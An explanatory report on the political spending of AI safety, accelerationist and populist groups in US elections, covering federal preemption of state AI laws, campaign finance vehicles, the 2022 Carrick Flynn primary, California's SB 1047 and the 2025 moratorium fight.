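# How AI safety groups engage in electoral politics

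## The groups, the dispute over who regulates AI, and the rules on campaign money

The AI safety movement consists of researchers, donors and advocates who believe advanced artificial intelligence could cause catastrophic harm and want rules or limits to prevent it. Since 2022, some of them have tried to shape American elections by raising money, running advertisements and backing or opposing candidates for Congress. Their main opponents, usually called accelerationists, want companies to develop AI fast, under light regulation. The accelerationists' political groups prefer the term "pro-innovation". A third camp, the AI populists, worries less about catastrophe than about the AI industry's power over jobs, communities and politics, and it campaigns against the industry's political spending.

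By 6 November 2026, three days after the midterm elections, political committees devoted to AI had spent $72.3 million urging votes for or against candidates. The figure comes from *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute. Accelerationist committees spent $27.9 million of this, and safety and populist committees together spent $44.4 million. The total covers only the candidate spending that committees reported to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees money in federal elections. It excludes lobbying and advertisements about an issue rather than a candidate.

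The term "AI safety group" can refer to three kinds of organization. Research charities study the risks of AI systems and publish their findings, and US tax law forbids them to take part in a candidate's campaign. Lobbying nonprofits press legislators to pass or reject bills, and may also do some election work. Election spenders, most of which are super PACs, exist to elect or defeat particular candidates. The three kinds are easy to confuse because one donor can fund them all.

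### Who should write the rules for AI

Much of the election money follows from a dispute over whether Congress or the states should regulate AI. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so state legislatures have been writing their own rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Accelerationists want federal law to override state AI laws, which is known as preemption.

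Utah's HB 286 is an example of the kind of state legislation that preemption would block. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, wrote the bill to cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant to catch only the largest models. The strictest requirements applied to developers earning at least $500 million a year, which would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. Whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill", and that the bill died in the Senate. Republicans disagreed over the bill, which is one reason the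 groups in this field spend money in both parties.

Accelerationists mostly object to the burden of fifty different sets of state rules. President Trump declared in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future, the main super PAC on this side, told TechCrunch that a patchwork of state rules would "slow us in the race against China" (the interview reappears in BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*). At a panel in December 2025, Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, complained that some state online-safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. He expects such conflicts to hurt small companies most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

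CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The estimate deserves little weight because nearly all of it, about $561 billion, is extra tax revenue that CCIA's chief economist expects from faster AI adoption, and that figure depends on the trade group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

On the same panel, Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy" that had acted because Congress had not. He said of a proposal to freeze state AI laws for three years, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." He would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states handle matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wanted Congress to find the strongest protections in state law and match them.

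That division might suit the safety movement, since its main concern is catastrophic risk. The movement objects to preemption that cancels state laws without replacing them. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*, from December 2025, argues that almost everyone would prefer federal rules to state ones, and that the problem is asking Congress to cancel the state rules without writing any of its own. Some accelerationists do want that. Nathan Leamer, who directs Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, confirmed to TechCrunch that his group supports preemption even without new federal consumer protections specific to AI. He argued that existing law on fraud and product liability is enough, and that courts can deal with harms as they arise.

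The underlying disagreement is about what kind of harm to expect from AI. If AI causes the same sort of injuries as other products, then letting companies go ahead and having courts compensate the victims is a normal American way to regulate it. People who fear a catastrophe find this approach inadequate because they think a lawsuit afterward would be useless.

Federal proposals to override state AI laws have become narrower. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an executive order that December set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework that would override state laws on developers' liability and create no new federal agency to write rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). In June two House members, the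 Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, circulated a draft with a three-year limit on preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the preemption.

The FRONTIER Act, which the pair introduced in July, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, the core of Fiefia's Utah bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that on 19 November, after the elections, Trahan released an outline that turns the clause into "floor preemption". Under a floor, federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws survive.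 Companies could still face different rules in different states, which the industry set out to end.

Whichever version passes, one vote in Congress could settle questions that advocates would otherwise fight over in each of the fifty states. Both sides therefore care a great deal about who serves in Congress.

### Four legal vehicles

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) decides what an organisation may do while keeping its tax status, and the FEC sets the reporting rules and enforces the limits in federal elections. A single campaign may use four funding vehicles, each with its own rules on who may give, how much, and what the public learns.

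Charities organised under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code can accept tax-deductible gifts of any size. They may not support or oppose any candidate, and they may do only limited lobbying (Chung, 2024, *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*). Most are subject to a vague rule that lobbying be "no substantial part" of what they do. They can instead choose a numerical limit, which lets them spend on lobbying 20 percent of their first $500,000 in spending and smaller shares of the rest, up to $1 million a year. A charity reaches that cap when it spends about $17 million. Nonpartisan research does not count as lobbying. Charities give the IRS the names of large donors, generally those who gave $5,000 or more, but the public copy of the filing omits the names unless the charity is a private foundation.

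A **501(c)(4)** is a lobbying nonprofit, legally a "social welfare organization". It too may take unlimited gifts, though donors generally get no tax deduction. It may lobby without limit and may campaign for candidates as long as campaigning is not its primary activity. There is no fixed threshold for "primary", and the IRS weighs spending, staff time, volunteers and purpose case by case. The IRS proposed clearer rules in 2013 but dropped them after receiving a record number of public comments. Federal spending laws have since barred it from writing new ones.

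The nonprofit's annual tax return is public and shows the amount of each large gift. Since 2020 the return has not had to name the donors, even in the copy sent to the IRS. It must still list every political organisation the nonprofit paid, with the amount. If the nonprofit buys election advertisements itself, it must report them to the FEC once they cost more than $250 for a given election, according to the FEC's *Other filers*, and it may then have to name certain donors too.

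This is where most "dark money" comes from, meaning political spending whose original donors are not disclosed. *Money in Politics Roundup* (Massoglia, 2025) puts total dark money in the 2024 elections at a record $1.9 billion across all causes.

A political action committee, or PAC, registers with the FEC to spend money on elections. A **super PAC** is a PAC that makes only independent expenditures, which urge a vote for or against a candidate without coordinating with a campaign. It may not give money to candidates. Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision allowed companies and unions to spend freely on election advertisements and an appeals court then removed the limits on gifts to committees that make only independent expenditures. The FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* lists individuals, companies, unions and other committees as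 donors that may give without limit. Foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks and federally chartered corporations may not give.

Super PACs must file monthly or quarterly reports naming everyone who gives more than $200 in a year. Their spending becomes public much sooner. According to the FEC's *Independent expenditures*, a committee that has spent $10,000 or more on a race must report the spending within 48 hours after an advertisement appears. From the twentieth day before the election, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours.

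A 501(c)(4) may set up its own super PAC and pay the PAC's running costs. The FEC approved this arrangement in 2010 for the Club for Growth, a conservative nonprofit (*FEC Permits Unlimited Contributions to Independent Expenditure-Only PACs*, 2010). Both main AI networks pair a nonprofit with super PACs.

**The employee-funded PAC.** A company's own PAC (legally a "separate segregated fund") is the traditional type and by far the smallest. The company may pay for the office and the fundraising, but the money for candidates must come from employees, executives, stockholders and their families, who may each give up to $5,000 a year. Unlike a super PAC, it can give money directly to a candidate, up to $5,000 per election once it has enough donors and recipients to qualify. The limit for an individual is $3,500 per election, according to the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025). Primaries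 and general elections count separately. The reporting rules are the same as for a super PAC's donations.

### What counts as coordination

The case for letting super PACs take unlimited sums rests on their independence from candidates. The FEC's *Coordinated communications* sets out a three-part test, and an advertisement counts as coordinated with a campaign only if it meets all three parts. Someone other than the campaign must pay for it. Its content must be of a listed kind, such as an explicit call to vote for a candidate, or a mention of a House or Senate candidate in the candidate's district or state within 90 days of the election. The conduct of the two sides must also meet the FEC's standard for coordination.

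A super PAC and a campaign can coordinate in several ways. The campaign might ask for the advertisement, agree to a suggestion of one, or help choose its audience or timing. The two sides might discuss the campaign's private plans. A consultant or former staff member who worked for the candidate in the previous 120 days might pass on useful inside information. No formal agreement is necessary. When all three parts of the coordination test are met, the law treats the advertisement as a contribution to the candidate, which a super PAC may not make.

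In practice, the coordination rules leave campaigns and super PACs a lot of room. Most of the conduct rules do not apply to information from a public source, such as a candidate's website, so a campaign can post the message it wants on television where a super PAC can read it. A consulting firm may work for both a campaign and a super PAC if it keeps the two teams apart under a written policy. Candidates may also ask donors to give up to $5,000 each to a super PAC. *From Dysfunctional to Destructive* (2025), by Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter rules, lists more recent FEC decisions that loosened the restrictions, including one that lets candidates coordinate with super PACs on paid door-to-door canvassing. Enforcement has also been limited. In October 2025, Massoglia reported that the FEC had only two of its six commissioners and had lacked a quorum since May.

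### The ban on federal contractors

A company that sells to the US government may not spend on federal elections. The ban starts when contract negotiations begin or when the government sends out its request for proposals, whichever comes first. It lasts until the work is complete or negotiations have ended, whichever is later. The FEC's *Federal government contractors (2024)* states that the ban covers gifts to super PACs as well as to candidates and parties, and that contractors may not make independent expenditures themselves.

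There are three lawful ways around the ban on contributions by federal contractors. The ban does not cover state and local elections, a contractor may run a PAC funded by its employees, and its officers, employees and stockholders may give unlimited amounts of their own money to a super PAC. The last exemption matters most for AI companies, because it lets the president of a laboratory with a defence contract make a donation that the laboratory cannot.

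It is less clear whether the ban covers gifts to a 501(c)(4). The ban extends to contributions "to any person for any political purpose or use", which could include a nonprofit. But a 501(c)(4) may mostly do lobbying, and it is not obvious when a general gift to it has a political purpose. Campaign Legal Center notes that the FEC has generally enforced the ban but relies on outside watchdogs to find illegal gifts and file complaints.

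### Following $10 million

In a hypothetical case, a software company with no federal contracts gives $10 million to a 501(c)(4) in March. The nonprofit spends $40 million a year, mostly on lobbying and public education, so it can probably spend $10 million on elections without making them its primary activity. At this point the public can't see the donation. Long afterwards, the nonprofit's tax return will show a $10 million contribution without the donor's name.

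In April the nonprofit transfers the $10 million to a super PAC, whose next monthly report, in May, lists the nonprofit as the donor. The nonprofit's tax return will eventually show the same payment. A reader who put all the filings together would see $10 million reach the nonprofit from an undisclosed source and then go to a super PAC. The reader might draw a conclusion but could not prove it.

In May the super PAC takes the most visible step, buying television time before a primary on 23 June. Viewers see its name on the screen, and within 48 hours it reports to the FEC how much it spent and whether the money was for or against the candidate. The super PAC's public donor records name the nonprofit, but not the company that gave to the nonprofit. If the company had given directly to the super PAC, its name would have been public in the next report.

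The timing of a transfer matters as much as its route. If the nonprofit transfers the money in the first week of June, a super PAC that reports monthly will disclose it in July, after the vote. This lag can make super PACs appear to have spent more than they raised. In July 2026, Citation Needed's tracker showed that the three super PACs in the Public First network, on the safety side, had raised $9.2 million and spent $20.8 million, most likely because the spending reports had arrived and the donor reports had not. Any total for a super PAC therefore needs a date and a label showing whether it counts money raised or money spent.

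Donors can choose to name themselves. The AI company Anthropic announced its gifts to the nonprofit at the head of that network, although the law did not require the nonprofit to identify Anthropic as a donor.

### The main organisations

Most of the groups in this field belong to one of two networks, each with a super PAC for each party. The table draws on Gage and Citation Needed, and on Urwin's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* for Meta's super PACs.

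| Organisation | Camp | Legal form | Task | Main known backers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | AI safety | 501(c)(4) | Heads the Public First network | Anthropic |
| Public First | AI safety | Super PAC | Network's lead super PAC | Same network |
| Jobs and Democracy | AI safety | Super PAC | Democratic candidates | Same network |
| Defending Our Values | AI safety | Super PAC | Republican candidates | Same network |
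| Leading the Future | Accelerationist | Super PAC | Heads its network | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman |
| Think Big | Accelerationist | Super PAC | Democratic candidates | Same network |
| American Mission | Accelerationist | Super PAC | Republican candidates | Same network |
| Build American AI | Accelerationist | 501(c)(4) | Advocacy for one federal framework | Need not disclose donors |
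| American Technology Excellence Project; Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California | Accelerationist | Super PACs | State races | Meta |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI populist | Super PAC | Opposes candidates tied to AI money | AI-industry employees, teachers' unions |
| Tomorrow Together | AI populist | Super PAC | Opposes candidates tied to AI money | Democratic Party donors |

### Why outside money goes to primaries

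In many congressional districts, one party wins so reliably that whoever wins its primary, the earlier vote that picks its candidate, goes to Congress. Far fewer people vote in the primary than in the general election. The candidates all belong to the same party, so voters cannot choose by party, and many will not have heard of any of them.

In a hypothetical district where 60,000 people vote in the primary and 300,000 in the general election, a super PAC with $2 million can spend $33 per voter in the primary or less than $7 per voter in the general election. The candidate it opposes cannot easily match that spending. With a limit of $3,500 per donor, raising $2 million takes at least 572 donors.

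This argument is about opportunity and does not establish that the advertisements change many votes, but it does affect how to interpret a super PAC's record. Gage finds that nearly all of Leading the Future's wins in November 2026 came in safe seats, where the party's nominee would have won without help. If the money made a difference in those districts, it did so in the primary.

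## Oregon, 2022: a first attempt to elect a candidate

Oregon gained a sixth seat in the US House of Representatives after the 2020 census. The new district had no incumbent, and nine Democrats ran in the primary on 17 May 2022. One was Carrick Flynn, a 35-year-old AI policy researcher who had never run for office. Protect Our Future, a super PAC funded mostly by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, spent more than $10 million to get him elected. Flynn came second, with half as many votes as the winner, state legislator Andrea Salinas.

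### A candidate from effective altruism

Flynn said he grew up poor in Vernonia, Oregon. He attended the University of Oregon on a scholarship and then Yale Law School, according to OPB (2022), the state's public broadcaster. He later co-founded GovAI, an AI governance research group, and published work on superintelligent AI with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He moved back to Oregon in 2020.

He was also an effective altruist, a member of a movement that tries to find the most beneficial use of money and time. Many effective altruists think that advanced AI and engineered pandemics could each kill a large part of humanity, and that few people work on preventing either. They therefore think one more dollar or one more sympathetic member of Congress could do unusual good. The two causes share donors and some researchers.

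In public, Flynn ran on pandemics. In March 2022, his campaign manager, Avital Balwit, listed his priorities as preventing pandemics, preparing for floods and wildfires, and bringing manufacturing jobs to the region. AI was not on the list, probably because voters had just lived through two years of COVID and ChatGPT was still six months away. But pandemics do not seem to have been a cover for AI. *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid*, a review that a supporter posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as the results came in, was written for readers who already cared about AI risk. It still described the main benefit of a win as progress on pandemic prevention, with an outside chance of getting President Biden's prevention plan through Congress.

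Bankman-Fried, who co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was an effective altruist too. By 30 June 2022 the super PAC Protect Our Future had raised $28 million, including $23 million from him and $1 million from Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering. Bankman-Fried also helped fund Guarding Against Pandemics, a nonprofit that his brother Gabe ran and that lobbied Congress for money to prevent the next outbreak.

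### What the outside groups spent

The figures for most committees come from FEC data in ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures* and *Oregon's 6th District House Race*. The figure for Justice Unites Us, a group that aims to mobilise Asian American and Pacific Islander voters, comes from Justice Unites Us PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2022). All the figures are for independent expenditures in the primary only.

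| Committee | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Protect Our Future | For Flynn | $10,452,690 |
| Protect Our Future | Against Salinas | $935,705 |
| House Majority PAC | For Flynn | $939,477 |
| Justice Unites Us | Canvassing for Flynn | $846,581 |
| BOLD PAC | For Salinas | $1,028,301 |

Bankman-Fried had given money, directly or through another committee, to all three groups that backed Flynn, but voters could not easily have known this. Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn Are All Backed* (2022) traced the connections. House Majority PAC, the main super PAC for House Democrats, had received $6 million from him, but the donation became public on 20 April, after the PAC had bought its advertisements for Flynn. Justice Unites Us started spending in April, so its donor report was not due until 20 May, three days after the vote.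 That report listed Protect Our Care, a health care group, as the only donor, but Protect Our Care told the newspaper it knew nothing about the gift. Justice Unites Us then amended the report to list Protect Our Future and called the original entry a "typo".

A rival campaign also complained to the FEC that Flynn and Protect Our Future were coordinating illegally. Balwit called the complaint frivolous. Willamette Week's *Congressional Campaign Alleges Super PAC and Democratic Candidate for Oregon's New Seat* (2022) reported that Flynn's campaign produced YouTube statistics as evidence that a video at issue had been public at the time. If so, the coordination rules' exception for public sources would cover it.

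### The result and the cost per vote

| Candidate | Background | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrea Salinas | State representative | 26,101 | 37.0% |
| Carrick Flynn | AI policy researcher | 13,052 | 18.5% |
| Cody Reynolds | Businessman and veteran | 7,951 | 11.3% |
| Loretta Smith | Former county commissioner | 7,064 | 10.0% |
| Matt West | Engineer at Intel | 5,658 | 8.0% |
| Kathleen Harder | Chair of the Oregon Medical Board | 5,510 | 7.8% |
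| Teresa Alonso Leon | State representative | 4,626 | 6.6% |

Two write-in or minor candidates are usually left out of such tables, but here Ricky Barajas took 0.4 percent and Greg Goodwin 0.3 percent.

The three committees together spent $12.2 million in support of Flynn, or about $938 for each vote he received. Including the advertisements against Salinas, the total rises to $13.2 million, or about $1,009 per vote. Flynn's own campaign spent another $1.1 million, bringing the total to $14.3 million. Klee's figure of "about $14 million", in *How to win an election*, probably refers to this total. BOLD PAC, the campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, spent about $39 for each vote Salinas received.

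The money probably added a fair number of votes, though we can't work out how many from these averages. Flynn began as an unknown and finished ahead of a sitting state representative and a former county commissioner, which would be hard to explain without the advertising.

### Explanations for the defeat

Flynn's supporters and critics agreed that he was an outsider. He lacked recent involvement in local politics and had voted in only two of the previous thirty elections, though he lived abroad for much of that time. Where he was born seems to have mattered little. *Some potential lessons* could find no rival who had grown up in Oregon, and *Oregon's new Congressional district draws a big field of candidates* (Stites, 2022) noted that some candidates did not live in the district.

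The best evidence for this comes from Greenough, a local Democratic organiser who replied to the forum post. She reported that FEC records listed fewer than 10 contributions to Flynn from Oregonians outside his family, against more than 750 for Salinas. Greenough clearly preferred Salinas, and some local gifts may be missing because campaigns need not name donors who give $200 or less, but the gap is very large. She also thought the advertisements were ineffective, because viewers could see three in an hour of television and still not know what Flynn had done. People asked her what it meant that he had "directed a billion dollars to health programs".

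Another explanation is that the money caused a backlash, as it certainly did among politicians. House Majority PAC normally spends against Republicans, and its decision to choose between Democrats angered people who had nothing against Flynn. Senator Jeff Merkley, who had endorsed nobody, called the intervention "flat-out wrong", according to Willamette Week's *Candidates for Oregon's New Congressional Seat Agree on One Thing* (2022). East Oregonian's *Democratic rivals say Oregon's new congressional district is not for sale* reports that six of Flynn's rivals criticised the spending at a joint event in Salem on 12 April. BOLD PAC also objected, and spent a million dollars supporting Salinas.

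A backlash among voters is much harder to show. A Public Policy Polling survey on 2 and 3 May put Salinas at 18 percent and Flynn at 14, with at least 23 percent undecided. In the primary two weeks later, Salinas doubled her share and Flynn gained less than five points. That fits a backlash, but it also fits the simpler explanation that undecided Democrats settled on an experienced legislator with the governor's endorsement. One poll with a four-point margin of error can't distinguish between the two. Commentators offered the backlash explanation again in June 2026, when Alex Bores ran in New York's 12th district.

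Near the end of the race, Protect Our Future shifted most of its spending from supporting Flynn to attacking Salinas. Its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2022) gives a running total of $10.2 million for the race on 4 May. After that, the PAC reported only about $230,000 more in support of Flynn, but it spent $936,000 on advertisements attacking Salinas, starting on 11 May. Greenough called these advertisements "clearly false" and thought they contradicted what effective altruists said they wanted from politics. The advertisements may have cost Flynn goodwill, but he was already behind when they began.

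### The same donor in other primaries

Support from cryptocurrency money does not seem to have been enough on its own to make a Democrat lose. Protect Our Future backed 17 other Democrats in House primaries that year, and 15 of them won or, in California, advanced to the general election. The two who lost were Adam Hollier in Michigan's 13th district and Joshua Lafazan in New York's 3rd.

*Some potential lessons* argued from the early results that the crypto label stuck to Flynn because he had no political record to set against it. Opponents attacked the PAC's other candidates in the same way, and the attacks mostly failed. This explanation is plausible, but the 17 races are a weaker test of it than they look because the PAC could pick likely winners. Several of its choices, including Lucy McBath in Georgia and Shontel Brown in Ohio, were already in Congress. Experience also did not decide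 every race. Hollier lost despite being a state senator, and Maxwell Frost, a 25-year-old organiser who had never held office, won in Florida with nearly $1 million in support from the PAC. Frost had years of activism behind him, though, which suggests that a candidate needs political relationships more than previous office.

The size of the spending also complicates the comparison. The next largest beneficiary was McBath, with about $1.9 million, less than a fifth of what the PAC spent for Flynn. The post argues that this probably didn't matter, because people react to $1 million and $10 million in much the same way. They may react that way to a number in a newspaper, but the $10 million also bought advertisements that Salem Reporter's *House Democrats' PAC buys ads for Carrick Flynn in CD6* described as "inescapable on TV". It also set a record for spending by a single PAC on a House primary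 candidate. Flynn was both the least established candidate and the one with by far the most money, so we can't determine from the other races which of the two hurt him.

### What supporters concluded

Supporters disagreed about whether to try again. *Some potential lessons* was optimistic, treating second place out of nine as a good result for someone with so many avoidable handicaps. It guessed that more than 30 percent of American effective altruists would have a decent chance of reaching Congress if they committed to a community and practised. An 18-point loss after $13 million of outside help is weak evidence for such optimism. The paper's more modest practical advice was to hold local office first, build relationships years ahead, and vote in every election.

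The post also criticized how the movement had reasoned. Before the vote, a betting market gave Flynn and Salinas about even odds, and some supporters took this to mean that the race would be close and a small donation might decide it. But even odds can also mean that nobody knows who will win, and the winner's margin may still be large.

One supporter estimated that individual effective altruists gave about $900,000 to Flynn's campaign. Some members thought the movement had made it hard to question this support. Oliver Habryka, a prominent forum user, wrote during the campaign that community leaders would socially punish anyone who criticised Flynn. A commenter in *Choosing causes re Flynn for Oregon* disagreed, expecting that critics with solid arguments would not suffer much, but conceded that people had challenged weak arguments for Flynn less than weak arguments against him.

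Others asked whether the money could have worked. *Early spending research and Carrick Flynn* collects a forum exchange in which one user cited political scientists' doubts that donations change results. Another replied with a 2017 study by Bonica that found early fundraising matters far more in primaries than in general elections. The study may not apply here, because a candidate who raises money early usually has many supporters, and a super PAC with one main donor does not provide that.

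*EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power*, a later review, argued that effective altruists in elected office would be somewhere between neutral and harmful, and that the movement would do better to influence officials who already hold seats. Greenough had similarly argued that the out-of-state donors in this race could have used the same money to interest Salinas in pandemic preparedness. Another forum user reasonably asked Greenough for evidence that lobbying works better than electing allies. Still, Salinas won the seat soon after the movement had helped pay for attacks on her.

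### After FTX

In May 2022 Bankman-Fried said on a podcast that he might spend $1 billion on the 2024 federal elections. By autumn he had largely stopped spending. Willamette Week's *Outside Spending Dominates in Oregon's Congressional Swing Districts* (2022) reported on 31 October that he had "ghosted" Democrats in the general election. Protect Our Future spent nothing on the November race in Oregon's 6th district, which Salinas won by less than three points. The PAC finished the year with $334,468, according to ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac*.

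FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, three days after the election. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Prosecutors said he had used customers' deposits to make more than $100 million in political donations. Singh and another FTX executive, Ryan Salame, pleaded guilty to campaign finance offences for making donations in their own names with other people's money. FTX's new managers asked politicians to return the money.

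One of the more reassuring conclusions in *Some potential lessons* was that bad press about a candidate and his donor had not hurt effective altruism's reputation. That was a reasonable reading of the coverage in May, but the collapse made it out of date, and by the end of the year the movement's best-known donor, Bankman-Fried, was under arrest. Other rich donors with the same concerns had done nothing wrong, but any opponent could now link them to him, and candidates considering their help had a new reason to ask where the money came from.

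## From a vetoed California bill to two rival super PAC networks, 2024–2025

After FTX collapsed, the AI safety movement put most of its political effort into lobbying rather than elections. Its most ambitious bill was California's SB 1047, which Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it, which in California means they helped write it and campaigned for it. The sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a charity that researches catastrophic risk; Encode Justice, which organised young people; and Economic Security California Action, which worked on economic policy and objected mainly to the power of large companies.

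### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described these models as so advanced that they were "not yet known to exist".

Wiener wanted to prevent what the bill called "critical harm". The text reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) lists mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also lists mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. It excludes harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

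Before training a model, developers had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down quickly, and write a safety protocol explaining how they would test for critical harms and when they would order a shutdown. The public and the state's attorney general would get a redacted copy. Before releasing the model, developers had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, and they could not release it if the risk was "unreasonable". Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

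The committee considered these requirements "not onerous", since the large developers already claimed to do most of what the bill required. It also corrected the misunderstandings that companies would need a state licence and would have to build a kill switch into software that other people download. Companies had to be able to shut down only the models they controlled.

The word "unreasonable" was difficult because a company would have had to guess how a court would later judge its precautions against a kind of accident that had never happened. Wiener softened the standard over the summer. The June version required a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risks, and the later text required "reasonable care", a more familiar standard in American law.

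### The opponents and the veto

The AI companies disagreed about the bill. Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. It considered the amended bill about halfway between the original and the version it had asked for. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta had sent Wiener letters of concern, and that Meta warned the bill would make California a bad place to develop AI.

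OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on the same day. It argued that weapons of mass destruction were a matter for federal agencies with the right expertise, that a "patchwork of state laws" would hold back innovation, and that the country needed a federal framework to keep its advantage over China. OpenAI would have left deepfakes, bias in hiring, and the building of data centres to the states. A year later, these arguments made up most of Leading the Future's platform.

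Trade groups went further and questioned whether the danger was real. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the harms "theoretical" because nobody had yet used a large AI model to cause mass casualties. That was true, but it is a weak objection to a bill meant to prevent the first case. Silicon Valley investors, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, also opposed the bill, according to *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*.

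Several of the bill's most influential critics were Democrats. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, said companies might incorporate elsewhere or decline to release models in California. Former Speaker Nancy Pelosi called the bill "ill-informed" after it passed the state Assembly, according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*. Both represented the Bay Area, where much of the industry is based.

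Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting mainly to its size threshold. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, and that a law covering only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a system, so a large model would face strict standards even for basic tasks.

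Wiener replied that the governor wanted a bill that went further and also one that went less far. Newsom's two complaints are consistent if the state regulates uses of AI rather than models, which is a respectable position. But that approach suits hiring software or medical devices much better than the harms in SB 1047, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon will ignore the use the developer intended.

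Newsom's veto gave OpenAI the outcome it wanted, but he rejected the company's central argument. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. He then convened a group of experts on the largest models. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, Wiener's next bill, SB 53, would turn the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law.

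The sponsors drew political conclusions from the veto. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the influence of the "deep pocketed tech industry". Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund claimed that the bill had inspired a national movement. Olle may be right about the industry's influence, but honest doubts about the bill would have led to the same veto. The sponsors had persuaded both houses of the legislature but not Governor Newsom, who faced pressure from the leaders of his own party.

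### The attempt to freeze state laws

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into President Trump's budget bill. The measure was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had also supported it. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, called it the "correct small government position", according to Birnbaum and Seddiq's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*.

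A budget bill of this kind needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but it may contain only fiscal measures. The Senate version therefore required states to stop enforcing their AI laws if they wanted a share of $500 million in new broadband funding. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued that the wording also endangered the $42 billion already set aside for the same programme.

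Opponents organised quickly. On 21 May, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media (2025) published a letter against the moratorium from 77 organisations. It had led the letter with Encode and two other groups. By the end of June the coalition had more than 130 members. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy group led by Brad Carson, ran a petition with the consumer groups Accountable Tech and Public Citizen. Axios' *Nonprofits launch petition against AI moratorium* (2025) reports more than 25,000 signatures by 4 June. ARI also brought Republican state lawmakers to a press conference, according to its *GOP State Lawmakers Push Back on AI Law Moratorium*. They included Doug Fiefia, who later wrote Utah's HB 286.

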